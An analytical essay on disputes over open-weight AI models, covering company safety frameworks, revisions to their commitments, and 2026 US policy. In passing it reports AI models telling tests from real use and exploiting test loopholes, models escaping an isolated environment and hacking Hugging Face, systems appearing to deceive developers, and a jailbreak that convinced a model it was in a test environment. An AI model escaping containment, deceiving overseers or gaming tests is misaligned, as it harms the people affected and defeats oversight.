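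The analogy with war has limits too. The winner of a legislative fight can't eliminate the loser, and a later legislature can repeal the law. Even for 1914, Fearon concludes only that German fears of growing Russian strength, combined with other causes, made war more likely. The closest application of his theory to AI, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, is about rivalry between states. It argues that a country nearing superintelligence could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

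### Test results that each side reads its own way

These pressures would matter less if a test could plainly show that a model was dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a developer may miss a dangerous ability.

A weak test can leave honest people about as far apart as before. Suppose a test flags 90 percent of dangerous models but also 60 percent of harmless ones, because the questions are easier than the real task. A restriction advocate who thought the model had a 50 percent chance of being dangerous should raise that to 60 percent after a positive result. An openness advocate who started at 5 percent should go to about 7 percent. If the test flagged only 1 percent of harmless models, the same result would raise their estimates to about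 99 and 83 percent.

People can also disagree about what a test should measure. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for further safety checks. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that OpenAI's standard is a moving target, tied to internal frameworks and without outside oversight. Small increases also add up. Ten successive models, each 10 percent more dangerous than the last, would raise the danger to about 2.6 times its original level without any single release breaking the rule.

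Public statements by the companies don't help much either. In July 1914 the German state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon explains that German leaders discounted Russian warnings because Russia had reason to issue them whether or not it would fight. A developer that calls its own model safe, or a closed-model company that calls an open competitor dangerous, has the same problem. A statement is more convincing when the speaker gives up something that a bluffer would be reluctant to give up. For example, a company that withholds a model it could have sold gives better evidence of danger than one that asks the government to withhold a rival's.

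Better information can turn a latent dispute into open conflict. Powell objects to theories that blame war mainly on uncertainty, because Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned what Hitler wanted. Better tests could likewise reveal that the two camps have different cut-offs.

### One release against many refusals

Publishing a model's weights ends the dispute over that model, but a decision to keep them closed can be reversed after any later review, change of management or change of government. Advocates of restriction therefore have to keep winning. If the chance of reversal were 5 percent each month, the model would have a 54 percent chance of still being closed after one year and a 29 percent chance after two.

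This also weakens the argument from repeated dealings, which help to keep patents in place. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't protect them, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. After a dangerous release, regulators can still punish the developer, but they can't retrieve the weights.

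The asymmetry between releasing a model and restricting it is smaller than it looks. Publishing one model doesn't settle what happens to the next, which may be the one that matters. A restriction also shifts burdens from one side to the other, even if it ends in release. Two years of delay can give restriction advocates much of what they wanted, because banks, hospitals and software companies have had time to strengthen their defenses, while openness advocates receive a model that has fallen behind the best.

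### The case for waiting

A respectable economic argument for putting off a decision is that a choice you can't reverse is worth delaying if you expect to learn something. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Publishing it brings a benefit of 100, but also causes a harm of 500 if it is dangerous. Publishing now therefore has an expected value of 100 minus 50, or 50. Now suppose that six months of study would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit of publishing to 80. The developer would then publish only a harmless model, so waiting has an expected value of 90 percent of 80, or 72. The difference of 22 is the option value of waiting.

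If the study reveals nothing, the developer has lost 20 and gained nothing, so option value depends on better evidence arriving. A developer that delays publication keeps both choices open, but a legislature that delays a law does so only if nobody publishes a dangerous model in the meantime. Defenders of the compromise can appeal to option value to justify postponing the rules, but the same reasoning implies that developers should postpone disputed releases until the rules exist.

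Much of the opposing case rests on evidence that did arrive, such as the companies' 2025 biological-weapons tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench rules that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) for regulating the few firms that build the most advanced models treats reducing uncertainty as one of regulation's main tasks, and arguably the most important for now. A legislature could therefore start by requiring developers to produce evidence, and postpone restrictions until it has seen the results.

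Early rules can also cover the wrong models. LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a draft report to California that a law might soon stop covering the systems it was written for unless someone keeps its thresholds up to date. If restriction advocates had won a detailed law in 2023, they might now be defending one that covers the wrong models, and they might have less credibility when asking for a better one.

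The disadvantages of acting early are clearest for a general pause on AI development in 2023. Models of that time posed little risk of catastrophe, so a pause would have prevented little harm. It would also have delayed researchers' work with the more capable systems that taught them much of what they know about making AI safe. A pause triggered by a threshold would have been better on both counts. Supporters of an early pause can answer that even a short one would have shown that pausing was possible and made the next one easier. But the deferred-conflict argument depends on the stronger claim that restriction advocates could have won more in 2023 than they can now. If they would have lost then too, they gave up little by waiting.

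Incidents might also settle the dispute where argument could not. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes this view of criminals who use open models for hacking. It argues that calling for action before any harm has occurred is thankless and uses up political capital, so advocates should do it only when waiting for the first incident would be too late. By that standard, early action is justified against takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. It isn't justified against criminal hacking, because the first attacks would probably be limited and would prompt a response. Biological weapons are a harder case, because the first successful attack could itself cause a pandemic.

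The first large incident of 2026 had an ambiguous effect on the dispute. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its models, running with weakened refusals in a test of hacking ability, had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the main host of open models. Restriction advocates could cite this as evidence that a dangerous capability had plainly arrived. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that openness advocates pointed out all week that Hugging Face had used an open-source Chinese model in its response. The attacking models were also closed, which mattered to their case. According to a reporter's notes, passed on by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, the attack had "not really" come up when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later visited Congress, though one hallway conversation is thin evidence about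 opinion in Washington. The notes also describe Altman as open to mandatory testing before release, with the caveat that the "right version matters a lot".

### Triggers that nobody signed

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* challenges the idea that people will respond once the evidence is in. The essay describes a commitment that a cautious person would have written in 2020 and proposes that companies honor it now. They would pause AI development if a system appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. According to the essay, AI systems have now done all of these things or come close, so companies should stop until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

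The essay's main point is that AI changes too gradually for any single year's change to make anyone act. A person who would have been alarmed in 2020 by a system that feigned agreement with its developers may, after several years of slightly more capable systems, regard it as a known problem. The essay also argues that it doesn't matter much whether AI has fully met each description, because a system should be restricted when it looks potentially dangerous. This is a demanding standard, and one of the essay's own examples involved a score that fell just short of the mark.

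Hindsight weakens the exercise. Nobody signed these commitments, and someone choosing triggers after the event can pick ones that have already occurred. A real group in 2020 might have chosen triggers that still haven't been met, or argued for months over what "some degree" of agency meant. Read literally, the agency trigger would also have stopped work on ordinary coding assistants, which is the kind of badly aimed early rule that LawAI warns about. A defender of waiting can conclude that people were right to abandon poor triggers as they learned more.

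If every threshold looks badly designed once a model has reached it, people will always have an argument for moving it, even if it was well designed. Anyone revising a threshold honestly would replace it with one that serves the same purpose at least as well, and would explain what was wrong with the original. The revision would also be more persuasive if it came before any model had reached the original threshold.

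### What would favor each view

The two accounts lead to different predictions about behavior near a threshold. On the deferred-conflict view, developers would loosen their commitments mainly when their own models approached the thresholds. People who had accepted a test would begin to doubt it after an unwelcome result. A company's business model would be the best predictor of its position, so a company that switched from open to closed models would change its policy views to match. And the longer it took to reach a threshold, the more often the promise attached to it would fail, as in the $2 billion example.

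If the opposing view is right, evidence will sometimes lead people to act against their own interests. A developer would hold back a profitable model after a bad test result, without waiting for rivals to do the same. Some openness advocates would accept a particular restriction after a test or an incident, and some restriction advocates would drop a demand after a capability proved harmless. Bills that failed for lack of evidence would pass once the evidence arrived, and they would define thresholds and consequences more precisely than before.

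Several events that look informative fit both accounts. A company that revises its thresholds may be correcting an error or escaping an obligation, so the timing and content of the revision matter more than the fact that it happened. A new limit on open models could result from evidence of danger or from lobbying by companies with closed models. One way to tell is whether the rule also applies to equally capable closed models. Continued open release without a catastrophe is also weak evidence, since the models may have been safe, attackers may have been slow to use them, or the threshold may still have been some way off.

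## What did AI companies do when their own thresholds came near?

In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that a new model had crossed one of the company's capability thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI found that one of its models had reached the Critical level for hacking ability, the highest in its framework. Both companies released the models with extra safeguards. Both had been rewriting their frameworks, and most of the changes weakened earlier promises.

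### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with a deployment standard to address misuse by customers and a security standard to address theft of the weights. Until the spring of 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, which meant that Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous requests and defended its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 would apply once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

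Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force that May, required the company to show that a model was safely below the threshold. To do so, it had to map the likely threats, test a version of the model without its trained refusals, allow for the fine-tuning a realistic attacker could do, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

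The written consequences were strict. If Anthropic couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights, depending on which standard it had missed. It also promised to pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

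Anthropic had the safeguards ready and announced them on May 22, 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Opus 4 did better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons, and that the company's modeling suggested a novice might be able to make something like Covid-19. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2, according to Anthropic's system card.

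Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes separate programs, called classifiers, that read users' prompts and the model's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic aimed them at long, step-by-step help with a weapon and didn't try to stop people from extracting single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, which used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them, because a thief would need to move a very large file.

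This is the clearest case of a company keeping an if-then commitment despite some disadvantage to itself and without waiting for proof. It helped that the company had prepared. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that it began work on the safeguards before any model needed them because it expected one soon would.

Anthropic had also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet eight days before the release, when version 2.2 took effect on May 14 and changed a footnote about theft by employees. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Those are the employees best placed to steal a model,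 but Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It published a marked-up copy of the text with the new version.

Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, points out that Anthropic also dropped a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out, the policy specified which capabilities would require ASL-4 but not which safeguards ASL-4 would require, and it lacked the "warning sign" tests promised in the original. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Lovely argues that a commitment means little if a company can revise it with so little public scrutiny. Anthropic replied that changes need the board's approval, in consultation with the Trust.

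Under version 2.2, a model could meet the ASL-3 deployment standard only if expert testers with realistic resources could not consistently get dangerous help from it. A footnote warned that this test might be "difficult or impossible" to pass if Anthropic released the weights. On that reading, the ASL-3 rule forbids open release above the threshold, as Karnofsky's example did. Accepting this required no change from Anthropic, which has always kept its best models closed.

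### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a month before Opus 4 appeared. Version 2 has two levels. High covers models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical covers those that could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

The new version let OpenAI adjust those requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. It disclosed the clause as item 11 in its changelog, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a comparison of successive versions of these frameworks.

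Anthropic's policy had a similar history. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the policy's escape clause widened between the first version and the second. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer seemed about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind added a provision in 2025 that let it weigh its models' risk relative to competitors' when deciding whether to deploy them.

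These clauses address a real problem, since a careful company that holds back while a careless one goes ahead loses business and may reduce the danger very little. They also change what the threshold measures, because a developer that invokes one compares its model with the least protected model on the market. The standard can then fall without anyone deciding that the original danger was overstated.

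### gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model in August 2025. Its framework required it to decide whether the model reached the High level. Since anyone could train away the model's refusals, OpenAI's researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could. For biology, they trained it with a web browser on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking contests that require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string.

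The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High in both fields. It was possibly a little better than other open-weight models in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much, and OpenAI released the weights.

The tests were stricter than those of OpenAI's open-weight competitors, and they examined what an attacker could turn the model into, which is the right question for an open model. They are less informative about whether OpenAI would keep a promise against its own interests, because the result allowed the release it had planned. OpenAI chose and interpreted the tests, and nobody knows what it would have done with a model that scored slightly above o3.

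Version 2 of the framework also added a footnote that matters for open models. Under it, a model distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. Zhu found no mention of the footnote among the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests went further than the footnote seems to require, but a later release could rely on it instead.

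### GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work didn't meet strengthened controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on hold until August 28. On September 1 OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later.

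OpenAI held back one ability, advanced hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's launch announcement described plans to widen access and to relax the safeguards for users in a program called Daybreak.

This is mixed evidence for the argument about deferred conflict. OpenAI announced an unwelcome finding about its flagship product and paused work for a time, which is the most demanding step a framework can require. But the pause came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the incident may explain the pause better than the threshold does. Less than four weeks separated the first public warning from the release. OpenAI responded to the Critical finding by releasing the product with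 some requests blocked. A closed developer can sell such a product, but an open-weight developer has no equivalent step, because users can remove the block.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet the safety rules for them. Version 2.2 still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risk "below acceptable levels". On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which contains no such promise.

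Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For models that can help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. If AI can greatly speed up AI research, the industry would need a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or by stealing it. For its own part, Anthropic promises research projects on security, closer monitoring of its staff and systems, and reports on progress. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

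Version 3.0 also requires Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only inside the company, and explain why Anthropic went ahead with them. The roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". Anthropic must appoint outside experts to review a Risk Report only when a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report.

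Anthropic's (2026) announcement gave three reasons. First, its models had approached thresholds without clearly crossing them, which it called the "zone of ambiguity". They passed the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported still gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and Washington cared more about competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. The announcement cited a RAND report which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

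Anthropic had done more than any other company to make thresholds work. It had written its old policy partly in the hope that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now conceded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case", which is close to what the deferred-conflict argument predicts about evidence near a threshold.

Anthropic also changed its thresholds at an awkward time. Under version 2.2, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, and Anthropic would have to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming hard and depended on more subjective judgments than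 it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement, and kept a higher threshold, the point at which AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then. Version 3.1 followed in April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, the fifth version in under five months.

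### Karnofsky's defense and the people who had relied on the promise

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer made the case for if-then commitments, joined Anthropic after it made its original promises and led the work on version 3.0. He argues that a company can't write good binding rules for a situation it doesn't yet understand, and that a bad rule may force it to take burdensome steps that do little for safety. He thinks ASL-3 worked because the target was difficult but possible, and he credits the policy with pushing many departments to build defenses they would otherwise have put off. But at the higher levels, protecting the weights from state hackers in the time available would have meant halting development, perhaps for years.

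He also thinks the rule distorted the company's judgment. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping, staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. He expects that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money, and he says he never counted on a lone pause. He says if-then commitments were meant to prepare the ground for regulation and that he had always provided for escape clauses. His primer did include one. He concedes that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a promise to pause regardless of what others did.

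Many people had taken it that way. Zvi Mowshowitz collects their objections in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, called the complaint lazy and quoted the commitment to pause. After version 3.0, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy's lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. He agreed that people should now expect less from such policies. Ruben Bloom recalls being told in 2022 that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI abilities, and later that the scaling policy was the reason not to worry.

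Mowshowitz describes the bargain in terms close to the deferred-conflict argument. He writes that many people worried about catastrophe saw these policies as a "de facto compromise" in which companies could go ahead for the time being because they had agreed to stop if they couldn't meet the conditions. On this account, the worried side stopped pressing for limits in 2023 in return for a promise that lasted until February 2026.

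He still thinks Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep the promise, and that it was better to do so before a release than during one. Habryka goes further, saying the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, though it should answer for having made it. Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favorable. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, they think the competitive problem is real, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new reports. They add that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic ought to lobby harder for regulation than it does.

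The dispute over whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on the escape clause. Anthropic had always reserved the right to match a careless rival, as its defenders can cite, but the clause applied only once a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Version 3.0 says that the situation it describes, in which careful developers stop while others race on, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the promise before the clause's condition had been met. The new policy lets it cross a threshold first, rather than only after another company.

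### Counting the changes

Cases like these can be cherry-picked, so a count of all the changes is useful. Twelve developers have a public framework, and Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could find. Seven of the developers had revised theirs. He traced twelve revisions sentence by sentence and compared 710 commitments. He counted any statement of what the company will do as a commitment, from "must" down to "may".

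He classified each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. He counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope or threshold, who was responsible, how firmly it was worded, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. He then read the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

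Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated them. Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, counting new commitments, and the accounts did not fully disclose 252 of them (64 percent). They omitted 30 percent of the changes entirely, and for another 34 percent they named the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. For example, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contained 86 material changes, of which the announcement disclosed 28 clearly, named only the general area of 31, and omitted 27.

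| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not fully disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
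| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

Companies were less open about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. Their accounts did not fully disclose 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent). Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold as AI research accelerating substantially from its 2020–2024 rate, giving a doubling as an example. In the new version it wrote only "historical rates", and it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu doesn't infer any intent to conceal, since the people who write changelogs may care most about what they have added. He proposes that the law require developers to list every change.

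The gap between 70 and 52 percent is less solid than the other results because it depends on changes that the companies partly disclosed. If only completely undisclosed changes count, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. There were also only 54 strengthenings to compare. Three of the eight revisions had only four strengthenings each, and another had two.

The 75 percent figure also depends on leaving out 173 new commitments. Counting each of them as a tightening would lower the share of weakenings to about 48 percent. That would be too generous to the companies, since a new commitment may promise very little, but the frameworks did grow while their existing promises loosened. The count also gives every change equal weight, so the end of Anthropic's promise to pause counts as much as a line about monitoring becoming less specific.

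A version of Claude first coded all 710 commitments, and other runs and models from the same family checked its coding. Zhu wrote the rules, was testing his own hypothesis and settled disagreements himself, and no other person coded the texts independently. Two other Claude models agreed with his final answers on whether a company had fully disclosed a change at a level of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement on whether a commitment had weakened was 0.92, so the 75 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure. Claude is also made by Anthropic, whose documents were among those it judged, though its coding did not make the company look good.

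The study can't establish whether approaching a threshold caused the weakening without knowing how close each company's best model was when it revised its framework. The pattern across companies gives some reason to doubt that it did. Naver, a South Korean company that is not among the leaders in building the most capable models, weakened 11 of the 15 existing commitments that it changed materially. Anthropic weakened 47 of 57 in October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3. Some of Anthropic's changes may have been meant to fix rules that worked badly. The company admitted at the time that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse. A skeptic would say that it relaxed the deadline because it had missed it. Companies may loosen first drafts because they were badly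 written, whether or not a dangerous model is near.

### Which promises held

The promises that held were ones the company could keep while still selling the model. Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 put a reasonable burden on its operations, and OpenAI could release Astra with its hacking abilities blocked. The promises that companies dropped or weakened were mostly about the future, and would have required a company to stop or to do something it thought impossible. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before any model had forced it to choose, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals more than a year before Astra. A company that can see a promise falling due has reason to revise it early, when the change looks like routine maintenance, rather than at the due date, when time inconsistency would predict trouble.

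That makes the early revisions hard to judge. A company that learns its promise is unworkable ought to say so before anyone relies on it further, and Anthropic did. But a company that never intended to keep its promise would do the same. The replacement for the old rule helps to tell the two apart. Anthropic's Risk Reports give outsiders more information than they had before, which counts in its favor. But nothing in version 3.0 would stop the company from going ahead with inadequate safeguards, as the pause was meant to do.

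What a rule requires under uncertainty seems to have mattered more than who applies it. In all of these cases the developer judged its own model, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 because its rule required it to act unless it could show that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI followed the same logic in its first step on Astra, pausing some of the work when it couldn't rule out the Critical level. If the rules had required proof that a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would by its own account still have been looking for that proof nine months later. Acting under uncertainty is much harder to sustain when the consequence is a halt, and the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work disappeared just as Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out.

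None of these decisions required a company to give up an open release it wanted. Anthropic's models and Astra were closed products from the start, and gpt-oss passed its tests. Openness and restriction advocates disagree most about models that fail such tests but that their developers intend to release openly.

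## What happened in Washington when open-weight models neared the frontier in 2026?

Between June and December 2026, officials in Washington had to decide what to do about open-weight models that were only months behind the best closed ones. They began without an agreed threshold for such models. In June they tied government review to a model's hacking ability, and in August they exempted open models from that review. By November the most prominent proposals concerned which country a model came from.

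### A classified threshold

In May President Trump planned to sign an order that would have required a 90-day government review of the most advanced models before release. The Next Web reports that he scrapped the signing ceremony on May 21 over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". On June 2 he signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409, which made the review voluntary.

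The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets a capability threshold, but reaching it has almost no consequence. Officials measure only a model's ability to hack, so the ability to help a novice make a pathogen would not bring a model under the order. The threshold is classified, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached it after consulting other officials. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, but it may also decline.

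The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not itself define a covered model, and that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part or if officials set narrow criteria. Because the criteria are secret, advocates of restriction can't check whether officials have set the threshold too high for any model to meet, and advocates of openness don't know whether a planned release would meet it.

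Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing an AI model. Lawyers at Jenner & Block predicted in *New AI Executive Order* that the fight over mandatory review would probably return if a later model posed unresolved hacking risks or if AI helped cause a major breach, and the fight returned ten days later.

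### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The licensing clause limits only what its own section authorizes, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. On June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter ordering the company to cut off access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

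According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. This account comes from a company whose product was off the market, and the government's evidence for its own view was given to Anthropic only verbally.

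Anthropic, however, accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay on June 11 calling for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and for government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) summarizes the essay. On June 12, Anthropic repeated its support for this power, but only if it is used through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

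The government lifted the controls on Mythos 5 on June 26 and on Fable 5 on June 30. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, calls the result a licensing regime that Washington officially denies running, with rules that officials seemed to invent as they went. He also reports that Anthropic was by then working with the government on a shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. That scale might have settled the dispute if it had existed earlier.

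Commerce could act within hours because the developer of a closed model can switch it off. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the same letter could have stopped Anthropic from distributing it further but would not have disabled existing copies. The episode also made open models more attractive. Kahn found that many more American firms were discussing them, since customers now knew that a closed model could become unavailable overnight. The most capable open models were all Chinese, and a firm that switched to one risked Washington cutting it off too.

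### Kimi K3 and the distance to the frontier

In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot concedes that K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories. Moonshot says K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

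Those are the developer's own results, and they concern useful work more than danger. Independent evidence is less direct. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that first appeared in a closed model in June would appear in a model anyone can download between October and January.

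Mindgard, a security company, tested an older model in the same family, Kimi 2.6. Over a week, its researchers interfered with the instructions that govern the model's answers and persuaded it that it was running in a secure test environment. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons such as sarin, CBS News reports. The test shows that the model's safeguards were weak, but not how much the answers would help a novice or add to what other tools already provide.

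It can be hard to tell whether an open model has matched the frontier. A cybersecurity research firm told the Wall Street Journal that another open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, had equalled Mythos. Kahn doubted it. From what the researchers described, GLM-5.2 could find many of the same software flaws, but so could several other public models. Mythos stands out because it can link flaws into a working attack without human help, and nothing indicated that GLM-5.2 could do that. Kahn thought some open model would probably be able to within months.

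### The July letter and Amodei's reply

By late July, press reports suggested that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of 25 companies and organizations published a letter opposing restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which appears on Nvidia's site. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and several investors. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon and OpenAI.

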